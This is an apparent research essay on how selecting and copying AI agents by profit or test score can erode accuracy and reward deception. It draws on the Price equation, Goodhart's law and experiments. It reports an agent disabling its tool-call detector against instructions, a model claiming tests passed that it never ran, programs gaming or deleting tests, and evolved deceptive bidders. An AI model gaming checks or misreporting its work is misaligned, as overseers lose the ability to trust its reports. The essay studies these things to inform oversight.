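The exchange ended in a disagreement about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, so Müller and colleagues want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. Boudry replies that the principle does not account for the harm of forgoing a technology. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of more harmful fossil fuels, and for the suspension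 of a Covid vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused. But he grants that a narrower principle, for catastrophic and irreversible risks, might be reasonable.

This dispute has little bearing on self-copying agents, because Boudry supports a ban on releasing them. It matters more for what Müller, Steels and Szathmáry demand, which is centralised and complete human control over all AI reproduction. That would affect many ordinary uses of AI. Rana and Singh, who commented on the same paper, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but think that regulators could not apply it without measurable thresholds. An operator who lets software copy profitable agents automatically, and rarely looks at them, falls somewhere between the two scenarios.

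## Selecting for one trait can change another

When software copies a profitable agent, it copies the agent's other traits too. An operator who selects only for profit can therefore change the accuracy or caution of a whole population without meaning to. How much these traits change depends on how strongly they correlate with profit, and biologists have worked out how to calculate the change.

### The Price equation in full

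The simple form of the Price equation, which came up with Hendrycks's argument, applies when every copy is exactly like its original. Rewritten prompts are not exact copies, so they need the full version. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in essentially this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is an agent's score on some trait, such as accuracy, and Δz is the difference between that score and the average score of the agent's copies. The symbol w now stands for relative fitness, the number of copies an agent leaves divided by the population average. E marks an average over the original agents.

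The change in a trait's average equals the covariance of the trait with relative fitness, plus the fitness-weighted average change in the trait from originals to copies. Gardner calls the first the selection term and the second the transmission term.

The proof starts with the average score among the copies, which is E(w(z + Δz)) because each original counts in proportion to the number of copies it leaves. Subtracting the old average, E(z), gives E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz). Since relative fitness, w, averages 1, E(wz) − E(z) equals E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the covariance of w and z.

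Suppose half of the agents in a market are terse and get 10% of their answers right, while the other half are thorough and get 90% right. Average accuracy is 50%. Terse answers cost less to produce, so terse agents leave twice as many copies. Their relative fitness is 4/3, and that of the thorough agents is 2/3. The selection term is then

½ × (4/3 × 0.10 + 2/3 × 0.90) − 0.50 ≈ −0.13

If the copies are exact, average accuracy falls from 50% to about 37% in one generation, although nobody selected against accuracy. With the same two-to-one advantage, it would fall to 26% in the second generation and 19% in the third.

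Now suppose the language model that rewrites the prompts tends to make them more careful, so each copy is five percentage points more accurate than its original. The transmission term is then +0.05, and average accuracy falls only to about 42%. If each copy gained 13 points instead, average accuracy would not change, which would completely hide the effect of selection.

Some critics consider the equation empty. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to advising a footballer to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner answers that this is vital information for a child who doesn't yet know the aim of football, and that the equation similarly defines what selection is. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, agrees that it is a mathematical identity, and adds that it can't be used to follow a population through several generations without further assumptions.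 The figures of 26% and 19% above, for instance, depend on the assumptions that terse agents keep their advantage and that copies stay exact. An operator can use the equation to decide what to measure, but not to predict which traits will spread.

### Correlated traits

Accuracy fell in this example because it was correlated with length. Correlated traits tend to occur together, so selecting for one also changes the other. CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits*, a supplement to a textbook on evolution, gives an example in which larger animals survive better and also have longer tails. The survivors will then have longer tails even if tail length doesn't affect survival.

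It also describes a real case from the Galápagos. In 1977 a drought killed most of the finches on the island of Daphne Major. The birds ate the small seeds first, and as the drought went on they had to crack the large ones. The survivors were larger in every trait that researchers had measured, including weight, beak depth and beak length. But the analysis found selection mainly for heavier birds and deeper beaks. Beak length may have increased only because it was correlated with weight and beak depth.

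The method for telling these cases apart comes from Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*. They fitted a regression of relative fitness on all the measured traits at once. Each trait gets a coefficient β, which estimates how much fitness changes with that trait when the others stay the same. The total change in trait i within a generation is

s_i = β_1 P_i1 + β_2 P_i2 + … + β_n P_in

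where P_ij is the covariance between traits i and j. The term with P_ii is the direct effect of selection on the trait, and the rest is indirect.

A trait can directly improve survival and still decline because it is correlated with a harmful one. *Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2017) works through data on 94 bugs that Arnold collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm, of which 39 were alive. With everything measured in standard deviations, thorax size had a direct effect on fitness of +0.58, so a large thorax helped a bug survive. But bugs with large thoraxes also tended to have large wings (the correlation was 0.71), and wing size had a direct effect of −0.74. The indirect effect through the wings was therefore 0.71 × −0.74, or about −0.53, which nearly cancelled the benefit. Smaller indirect effects through other body parts brought the total just below zero, and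 the survivors had, if anything, slightly smaller thoraxes. Similarly, accuracy could help an agent win customers and still decline if the extra text it requires costs more than those customers bring in.

The effects described so far occur within one generation. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, stresses that selection and inheritance are separate processes. Suppose terse agents were inaccurate only because operators gave them the hardest questions. Selecting terse agents would then leave a group with a poor record, but their copies would be as accurate as any others on ordinary questions. A correlation between traits has a lasting effect only if agents pass on both traits together.

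Traits unrelated to fitness mostly drift, with no consistent direction. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes lineages of models that copy themselves with changes. In one lineage, which had to learn to catch blocks, selection acted only on the task score, which rose from 0.475 to 0.96 in 72 steps. Features not under selection, such as a story that another lineage carried, drifted. A trait correlated with a selected one changes in a consistent direction, as a selected trait would.

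### The arithmetic market

Pilgrim and colleagues tested whether this happens to language-model agents. All twenty agents in their market ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking off. In each of 25 rounds, they all received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and the numbers changed every round.

Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the founding agents' prompts by rewriting one plain original, which told the agent only that it worked for an arithmetic-answering service and should submit its answer with a tool. Sonnet's instructions allowed it to add or remove constraints or change the framing, but did not mention accuracy, length or profit.

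Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy condition, an agent was also fined 500 for each wrong answer. In the token condition there were no fines, but agents paid one unit for every token they wrote (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. Its replacement started with 1,000 units and a rewritten prompt from a survivor picked at random among the five with the highest profit per round.

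In the token condition, an agent earns 100 a round whether or not it answers correctly, and pays 1 for each token it writes. An agent that writes 400 tokens per answer loses 300 a round. Its balance falls to 700, 400, 100 and then −200, so it goes bankrupt in round 4. An agent that writes 150 tokens loses only 50 a round. It reaches zero in round 20 and goes bankrupt in round 21, which gives it 17 more rounds in which it could become a parent. An agent that writes fewer than 100 tokens makes a profit and never goes bankrupt.

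In the accuracy condition, a wrong answer costs an agent a net 400, and it takes four right answers to make that up. An agent must therefore be right 80% of the time to break even in the long run. An agent that is always wrong goes bankrupt in round 3.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, along with the neutral control, in which random removal took the place of bankruptcy. The averages were:

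| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 to 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 to 25 | Founding lines left | Share of largest line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The two markets started out almost the same but ended far apart. Every run of the accuracy market finished with accuracy at least as high as that of every run of the token market.

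The reason is fairly clear from the prompts. Late prompts in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations" and "Accuracy always takes precedence over speed". In the token market they included "Do not write a single word" and "Silence is mandatory". These token-market instructions forbid the written working that a language model needs for long multiplication, though none of them is an instruction to give wrong answers. The model needs the working because it can use each intermediate result it writes down in the next step.

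Across all 1,751 agents that answered at least one question, those that used more tokens tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.82). The correlation was about as strong in the neutral control (0.78) as in the token market (0.81), so selection did not create it. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute it to the underlying model. Charging for tokens selected for short answers, and accuracy fell as well because the two traits were correlated.

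In eight of the ten token runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral runs. When one founder's descendants take over, anything else in its prompt can spread with them, whether or not it saves tokens. Biologists call this hitchhiking, and it is another way selection on one trait can change others.

The fall in accuracy resembles reward hacking, in which an agent obtains a reward without doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. But these agents had no reward to pursue. The optimising happened across the population, as some agents went bankrupt and others were copied.

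### What the neutral control is for

Removing and copying agents at random makes the selection term of the Price equation zero on average. The neutral control therefore roughly measures the effects of luck and transmission alone, and provides a baseline for judging the two markets.

Accuracy and length both rose in the neutral runs. With only ten runs, neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.117 for accuracy and 0.129 for length, after correction for multiple tests), but Pilgrim and colleagues say they cannot rule out some bias in the rewriting. The size of the changes in the other markets therefore depends on the baseline. Accuracy in the accuracy market rose by 57 points and ended 27 points above the neutral control. In the token market, accuracy fell by 27 points and ended 57 points below the control. If the neutral rise reflects a real bias, selection for short answers had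 to overcome a tendency towards more accurate ones.

In the final round, three of the four differences between the markets and the control were significant. The exception was length in the accuracy market, where agents wrote 443 tokens, compared with 383 in the control. Selection may have contributed little to that increase.

The control is an imperfect match for the accuracy market. It replaced two agents in every round, while the market replaced 0.74 on average, so the neutral prompts were rewritten more and probably overstate the effect of rewriting in the market. Any rewriting bias may also depend on the prompt, since a model that tends to elaborate on a plain prompt might leave an order to stay silent mostly unchanged.

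*Mutation Without Variation* (2026) studies how programs converge when a language model changes them repeatedly without any selection. It follows chains of 300 changes, tests 50 wordings of the instruction, and includes a conventional method of random mutation for comparison. If programs become alike without selection, similarity in an evolved population is weak evidence that some pressure favoured the traits its members share.

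*Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026) uses a finer control to test procedures that rewrite one agent's prompt to take on part of another agent's behaviour. It compares each result with what the same procedure produces when asked to take on none of that behaviour. Any change that appears in both cases comes from paraphrasing, not inheritance. The paper also notes that selection can raise a population's average merely by eliminating the worse founders, without producing anything new.

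### How far the result extends

Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because the link between written working and accuracy was already well known, so their experiment shows that selection can act through a known correlation. It does not show how often harmful correlations exist or whether anyone would predict them. The experiment also used a single model, and a pilot study helped set the rewriting instruction, population size and number of rounds.

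Other work suggests that some correlations are harder to foresee. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models on real conversations after rewriting the replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content. The warm models gave wrong answers to factual and medical questions more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

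The warm models also wrote shorter replies, which might have explained the errors, but adjusting for length still left a gap of 7.0 points. Ibrahim and colleagues then trained three of the models on cold, direct replies as a control, and these did about as well as the originals or better. The results show that warmth and accuracy can be linked in language models, though they don't show a population evolving, because the models were trained rather than selected. Where warmer agents are less accurate, users who choose the warmer of two agents would also tend to choose the less accurate one.

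Safety may be vulnerable in the same way. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that every model tested became gradually less safe as it trained on data it had generated itself. Pilgrim and colleagues mention a more surprising case, in which training a model to write insecure code made it misaligned in many unrelated ways.

Correlations can also change sign from one task to another. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) finds that models stay accurate on standard arithmetic when they reason for longer, but get worse at some other tasks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) finds that, on 115 benchmark problems where small models had beaten large ones, limiting the large models to brief answers raised their accuracy by 26 points.

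The gain would probably be smaller elsewhere. Hakim chose the problems because large models did badly on them, and almost any change of prompt tends to help on problems chosen that way. These problems also made up only 7.7% of the 1,485 in the study. Still, charging for tokens might not harm the answers on some tasks, and might even improve them, so an operator can't assume that a correlation measured on one task will hold on another.

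The agents in the arithmetic market did not trade, talk or set prices. Pilgrim and colleagues left these out to exclude strategy and collusion. They describe the design as close to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness. Competition between agents that can respond to one another might produce quite different traits.

### When buyers would notice

The token market was most artificial in paying in full for wrong answers. Few businesses would knowingly pay for arithmetic that is wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that agents that perform poorly are less likely to succeed where someone checks their work, but note that in some fields people cannot or do not check it.

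Verification might not be enough by itself. At the end of the two markets, the average agent in one used 443 tokens per answer and was 94% accurate, while the average agent in the other used 160 tokens and was 10% accurate. If buyers checked every answer and paid 100 units only for right ones, and each token still cost one unit, the thorough agent would lose 349 units per answer and the terse one 150. Selection would still favour the terse agent unless a right answer earned more than about 337 units.

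Buyers might instead pay 100 for every answer, check some of them, and impose the fine of 500 when they find an error. If tokens still cost one unit each, buyers would have to check about two-thirds of the answers before the thorough agent did better. Pilgrim and colleagues did not run a market that priced both traits, and agents between these two extremes might beat both. But the calculation suggests that selection is least likely to erode accuracy where a right answer is worth far more than the cost of the text needed to produce it. This condition holds for much professional work, but less often for cheap answers sold in bulk.

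Buyers also need to be able to detect a decline. A fall from 37% to 10% is easy to detect, since checking about 35 answers before and 35 after would reveal it four times out of five. Detecting a fall from 90% to 87% with the same reliability would take about 1,800 answers before and 1,800 after. Selection can produce a large decline through many steps of that size, and a buyer who compares each new agent only with the previous one may miss them all.

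Even a developer with extensive tests can miss a small decline in quality, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows. On April 16, 2026, the company added a line to its coding agent's system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. A broader set of tests then revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20. The episode involved the same trade-off between length and quality, although Anthropic wrote the instruction deliberately and it did not evolve.

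Users had been complaining since March, when Anthropic reduced the agent's default reasoning effort to make it faster. A separate fault later made it forgetful. At first the company had trouble distinguishing these complaints from normal variation in feedback. Programmers are unusually well placed to notice such problems, because bad code often fails when they run it. Someone who buys legal summaries or medical advice may not learn of an error until much later, if at all.

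A buyer might check an agent's answer by asking whether it is sure, but this can work badly when the agent has few tokens for its reply. Lee (2026) tested this check in *Room to Reconsider* by challenging small open models after they had answered multiple-choice questions. One model corrected 43% of its wrong answers when allowed up to 1,024 tokens for its reply, but only 12% when limited to 96. The challenge improved its overall accuracy only with the larger limit. A market that charges for tokens might therefore favour agents that make more mistakes and are worse at correcting them when a customer objects.

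Standard tests can miss a decline too. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained did about as well as the originals on common tests of general knowledge and mathematics, with one exception among the smaller models. A buyer relying on those scores would not have seen that the warm models were more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs.

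## When AIs are selected by an evaluation they can fool

A test score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the testers want. Selecting agents by score favours real quality, but it equally favours anything else that raises the score. Suppose evaluators copy whichever agent scores highest, and an agent's score is its usefulness plus whatever it gains by deceiving them. An agent with 5 points from usefulness and 3 from deception scores 8, and beats an honest agent that scores 7 on usefulness alone. If the evaluators replace the honest agent with the deceptive one, they see the score rise by one point, although usefulness has fallen by two.

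Deception here means any trait that leads evaluators to rate an agent above its real worth, whether or not the agent intends it.

### Goodhart's law

The usual name for this problem is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In its best-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In practice some measures hold up much better than others, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what makes the difference. They write the proxy as

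M = G + ξ

where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the goal and the proxy. Selection means keeping only the cases in which M exceeds some threshold m. Harder selection means a higher threshold.

Suppose usefulness and discrepancy vary independently across candidate agents, each following a bell curve of the same width, and an operator keeps the top 1% by score. The survivors will average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean in both usefulness and discrepancy. If the operator had selected on usefulness itself, they would have averaged 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in usefulness. Selecting by score still makes the population more useful, but it increases score inflation at the same rate.

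For bell curves in general, the survivors' average on the true goal at high thresholds is roughly

E(G | M > m) ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy and c the covariance between them. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, which guarantees that a + c is positive. The goal then keeps rising as selection gets harder, so they call this case benign. However, the correlation between score and goal among the survivors falls towards zero, so the score says less and less about which of the remaining agents is best.

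The sum a + c is the covariance between the goal and the proxy, and its sign determines whether selection helps, as the Price equation suggests. The covariance can be negative if the discrepancy varies more than the goal. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score comes, on average, with a quarter-point drop in the goal. This would happen if the least useful agents were by far the best at inflating their scores.

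If the discrepancy between score and usefulness has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values turn up fairly often, an extraordinary score is more likely to come from a huge discrepancy than from extraordinary usefulness. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a heavy-tailed example in which large discrepancies also go with low values of the goal, and show that the goal falls towards its minimum as selection gets stricter. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises related results in which optimising the proxy stays useful as long as the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy. Programs have found several exploits that earn full marks for no work, and these are the kind of discrepancy to worry about.

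### Organisms that hid from a test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms, small self-copying programs, cope with a high mutation rate. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster, and Ofria wanted to rule out such improvements. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

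Copying rates should therefore have stayed level. They did at first, but later rose. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying, so they looked harmless in the test and copied quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and it had to pass only once because the system tested organisms only when they mutated. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, as the experiment ran, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

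Ofria's experiment bears on Boudry and Friederich's doubt that deceptiveness could build up over many generations unnoticed. His organisms came to behave differently under test through mutation and selection alone, and his first countermeasure led to a subtler version of the behaviour. But they evolved by blind mutation, which Boudry and Friederich think is a poor model of AI development. Ofria also noticed the behaviour, because he could see copying rates outside the test. Operators of AI agents have a similar check only if they measure how agents perform in real use.

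Other programs in the collection gamed their tests more crudely. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, had to fix a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the program's output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests. In another experiment, one program deleted the files that held the correct answers. The test then gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers, so the scores no longer distinguished good programs from bad ones.

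Lehman and colleagues were looking for surprises when they chose 32 stories from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often evolving programs game their tests. But they think the most common surprise in their field is probably that researchers select for something other than what they intended.

### A coding agent that disabled a detector

The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite themselves, is an example with language models. In addition to the main coding runs, Zhang and colleagues used it to try to fix a fault in the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. In one log, it reported that six software tests had passed, though it had run none of them.

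The researchers scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it prevented the model from imitating tool calls. Their software recorded special markers whenever an agent really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent earned points by making real tool calls throughout and not imitating any.

Over 150 iterations, one agent scored 1.67 without gaming the evaluation. Its lineage had improved the logging of tool use and tried measures such as deleting the model's claims about tools it had not run. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. It had stopped recording the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing, but the original fault remained.

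The machine selects high scorers as parents more often, so the agent that had disabled its detector was, other things being equal, more likely to leave offspring than the one that had partly solved the problem. This is the same situation as the opening example, with its scores of 8 and 7, but in a working system.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that this kind of gaming was more frequent when they left it visible. Sakana AI, which helped to build the system, says in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the problem was quick to spot because the archive recorded every change. Ofria's organisms needed many generations to evolve their trick, whereas here a language model wrote it in a single edit and selection only had to preserve it.

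### A theory of AIs that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models where such selection would lead if it continued indefinitely. An AI system that designs its successor could change almost everything at once, so Harris replaces random mutation with an infinite tree of possible programs. Each program m proposes successor n with a fixed probability Q_nm, and no line of descent ever returns to an earlier design.

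Humans can't control what a program proposes, but in this model they control the computing power. A program's fitness, f, is the amount of computing power they allocate to its descendants. If y_m(t) is the quantity of program m in generation t, the next generation is

y_n(t+1) = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m(t)

If a program has fitness 3 and proposes design A two-thirds of the time and design B otherwise, one unit of it produces two units of A and one of B.

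A program's long-run success depends on its whole line of descent. Let Z_n(s) be the total quantity of descendants that one unit of program n has after s generations. Harris defines the lineage exponent of n as

g_n = lim Z_n(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

A lineage's exponent is the geometric mean of its average fitness over the generations. Suppose one lineage's average fitness alternates between 4 and 1. It grows fourfold every two generations, so its exponent is 2. A rival with a steady fitness of 2.2 grows by a factor of 4.84 in the same time and takes over, even though the first lineage has a higher arithmetic mean of 2.5. A program's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's exponent already reflects its best descendants.

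Fitness does not necessarily rise in this model. If every program proposes exactly one successor, there are no alternatives to select from, so fitness can fall towards zero when each successor is less fit than the last. A less fit program may also have descendants that are fitter than its parent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run on software repair, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

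### The locking condition

Harris proves that average fitness converges to an upper limit, f*, if reachable fitness has such a limit and the programs meet a condition called η-locking. Under η-locking, every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only produces further locked copies. When both conditions hold, almost the whole population also ends up with fitness close to f*.

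If η = 0.1 and f* = 10, some reachable program must come close to the limit, say with a fitness of 9.8, and its locked copies multiply by 9.8 in each generation. Together, all locked copies with fitness above 9.5 grow faster than the rest of the population. In the rest, programs with fitness of 9.5 or less multiply by at most 9.5. Fitter unlocked programs lose at least a tenth of their offspring to the locked group, so they add at most 9 times their own number to the rest. The ratio of the lower bound on the locked group's size to the upper bound on the rest therefore grows by about 3% per generation, or roughly 500-fold in 200 generations. The same argument works for any threshold closer to 10.

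Harris also considers a weaker condition, that each program has a probability of at least η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. The long-run geometric mean of fitness is then at least η × f*, but average fitness may keep fluctuating.

The drawback of locking is that, in the limit, almost every program is a locked copy, so hardly any of the population is still designing anything new. The convergence result also fails if fitness has no upper bound. New designs can then keep outgrowing all the locked copies even though most of their own offspring are useless, so a large share of low-fitness programs can keep reappearing.

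### What the model implies about deception

To study deception, Harris splits each program into two parts, one for capability and one for its strategy of deceiving evaluators. The parts change independently, and fitness is their sum:

f = f_C + f_D

Under locking and bounded fitness, the average of each part converges to its reachable maximum, because total fitness can approach its highest value only if both parts approach theirs.

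Harris assumes that usefulness and deception are independent, so the population can become deceptive without becoming less useful. If usefulness can reach 7 and deception 3, a program can reach both, and the population converges on a total of 10. Agents with a limited budget might have to choose between doing the work and making it look good, and selection could then make them less useful as well as more deceptive. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since a more capable system is probably better at deceiving. If so, selecting for capability alone would tend to increase deception.

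The result depends on deception bringing a net gain on average. Suppose an agent gains 3 units of computing power when it deceives successfully and loses 20 when it is caught. Deception then brings a net gain only if evaluators catch it less than about 13% of the time. Above that rate, f_D is highest for honest agents, and the same theorem predicts an honest population. But any variant that was harder to catch would lower the detection rate again.

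Harris suggests that basing reproduction on objective criteria would remove the pressure to deceive human evaluators, but not the pressure to exploit the criteria. The Darwin Gödel Machine case supports the second point, since the agent gamed a score produced by an automatic check.

Harris also considers utility, meaning how good the programs are for humans. If average utility varies continuously with fitness and is bounded, the population's expected utility converges to the value associated with maximum fitness. That value could still be low if people chose the fitness criterion badly. If harm has no limit, expected utility may not converge at all. Suppose all but one of a million programs contribute 1 unit of utility each, and the last does 10 million units of damage. The average utility is then about −9. Selection may make such harmful programs rarer, but that doesn't help if the damage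 they do can grow faster than their numbers shrink.

The programs in the model don't communicate, form coalitions, respond to one another or adjust their designs to what humans do. If agents could communicate, they might help one another deceive evaluators, or they might expose the deceivers. Lines of descent in the model can't merge, whereas real developers borrow code and data from many sources. The convergence theorems concern infinitely many generations and don't establish how long convergence takes. I would treat the deception result as a clear statement of what follows from rewarding deception, but as weak evidence about how much real evaluations reward it.

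### Simulated populations under imperfect tests

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studied what happens over a limited number of generations and whether better tests help. The simulations use no language models. Each simulated model is a set of "beliefs", and each belief has an alignment signal, which counts towards the test score, and a true value, which represents its effect on the world. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative.

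A test consists of questions that activate some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score, F, is an average of those beliefs' signals. Models then reproduce with probability proportional to e^(βF), where β sets the strength of selection, so true value has no direct effect on reproduction. A lead of 0.1 in the score makes a model about 4.5 times as likely to reproduce as its rival when β = 15, but only about 1.1 times as likely when β = 1.

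In the simplest version, offspring were exact copies of their parents. When signal and value were uncorrelated, selection raised the share of deceptive beliefs from a quarter to about 35%. This rise is expected because selection removes beliefs with a negative signal, and half of the beliefs with a positive signal are harmful. When the correlation was perfect, no deceptive beliefs remained. Stronger selection made populations settle sooner but had little effect on where they ended up.

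The final test score averaged between 0.39 and 0.43 whether the test tracked true value perfectly or not at all, so an evaluator who saw only the scores could not have told how good the test was.

Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters. Benign and deceptive beliefs had the same average signal, 0.7, but opposite average true values, while neutral beliefs were low on both. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of beliefs at the start, about 32% of the final population was deceptive. Part of this rise may come from how deceptive beliefs were counted, because the other clusters also contain some beliefs with a positive signal and a negative true value. When the deceptive cluster supplied 30% of beliefs at the start, the population's average true value fell to about zero.

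Adding mutation, which swapped beliefs at random, gave selection more variation to act on. Under strong selection, the final score rose from 0.70 without mutation to 0.96 with it. True value did not rise with the score, and with mutation it was slightly lower under strong selection (−0.083) than under weak selection (−0.058).

### What better tests did

Eicher tried two ways of improving the tests. The first was to keep replacing questions to target deceptive beliefs that had become common. On its own, this did not significantly change the score, and it lowered true value by 0.060. The second was to improve the evaluator by gradually strengthening the correlation between signal and value. This cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but the evidence that it raised true value was borderline. It also lowered scores by 0.101, which Eicher regards as an economic cost. But if the old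 score partly rewarded deceptive beliefs, a lower score from a better evaluator is not necessarily a loss.

Combining better evaluation, new questions and mutation worked best. True value rose by 0.122 and the deceptive share fell by 8.7 points, compared with a baseline that had none of the three. Eicher concludes that this was a significant improvement on all three measures, but the change in the score was not statistically significant. Eicher also didn't test the changes in pairs, so better evaluation plus mutation might have done just as well without the new questions, which did harm when used alone.

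The simulation improves the evaluator by raising a number, but in practice someone has to build a better evaluator while the agents are also changing. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) attempts this by evolving agents together with the programs that judge them. For Olympiad-level proofs, it anchors the evolving grader to human grades.

A more common precaution is to keep some of the tests secret. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much visible tests can mislead. It gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests checked the same features in combination. The agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 points lower. The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program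 length.

Stronger models had smaller gaps, and letting the agents search for longer did not reliably close them. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking. That seems too strong, since an agent can write a program whose features don't work together simply because it is incompetent. The distinction hardly matters for selection, because an operator who copies the agent with the best visible score will spread this kind of incompetence as readily as cheating.

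Selecting agents on scores they cannot see may reduce reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that repeatedly rewrites a research agent's code. The agent sees only a public score while it works on a task, but the system keeps a new version only if its solutions do better on private data. In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. On a family of tasks not used for selection, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent that human engineers had developed over two years.

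Nobody had selected directly against reward hacking. A likely explanation is that it was correlated with poor performance on the private data, since a solution that only inflates the public score gains nothing there. The evidence comes from only one line of descent, and a rate of 32% is still high. Repeated selection on the same private data can also favour agents that happen to suit that data. To check for this, Srikanth and colleagues ran the final agent on four outside benchmarks, and it matched or beat the human-engineered agent on all four.

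## What competition for customers, contracts and audiences rewards

Customers also select agents. A business that keeps one sales agent and drops another evaluates them, often with less information than a developer with a set of tests. It sees what the agents claim but not whether the claims are true. As in Harris's model, an agent's fitness then depends on both usefulness and deception, and how much each contributes depends on what happens to the agent after it makes a false claim.

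### Why a false claim can pay

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies a well-known result from economics to agents that hire other agents. An agent reviewing a contract might search a public registry for another agent to summarise certain clauses. It can read what each candidate advertises but can't inspect the model behind the listing.

The economist George Akerlof analysed this problem in 1970, using the example of used cars. Suppose half the sellers offer work worth 100 to the buyer that costs 80 to produce, and the other half offer work worth 40 that costs 20. Both groups make the same claims, so a buyer can't tell them apart and will pay at most the average value, 70. That is less than the good sellers' costs, so they leave the market. This selects against quality, because only the work worth 40 remains.

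Repeat business can make honesty pay. Suppose a seller earns a profit of h on each honest deal, and a satisfied customer returns each time with probability δ. That customer's future business is worth hδ/(1 − δ). A lie brings in an extra d once, but with probability q the customer discovers it and never comes back. Honesty is the better policy if

q × hδ/(1 − δ) > d

With h = 10 and δ = 0.9, the future business is worth 90, so a lie that gains 20 is profitable only if the chance of discovery is below about 22%. If δ is 0.5 instead, that business is worth only 10, and the same lie is profitable even if the customer always finds out.

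Checks make cheating more likely to be discovered, and a public reputation means that discovery does more harm to the seller, because other customers leave as well. Both are weakest for what economists call credence goods, such as medical or legal advice, where the buyer may never learn whether the service was any good. A known end date also weakens the incentive for honesty that repeat dealing creates, as Erlei and Meub (2026) explain in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. In the last round a seller has no future business to protect, so a self-interested seller cheats. Buyers expect this, so good conduct in the second-to-last round wins no future business either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

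### Bidders that rewrote their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) set up 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a client's contract. Each bidder has a private profile of its true costs, skills and deadlines. The client sees only what the bidders say and can't check it, and no future business is at stake. In one scenario, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charges at least $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. To be honest, either bidder would have to admit that it can't meet the client's terms.

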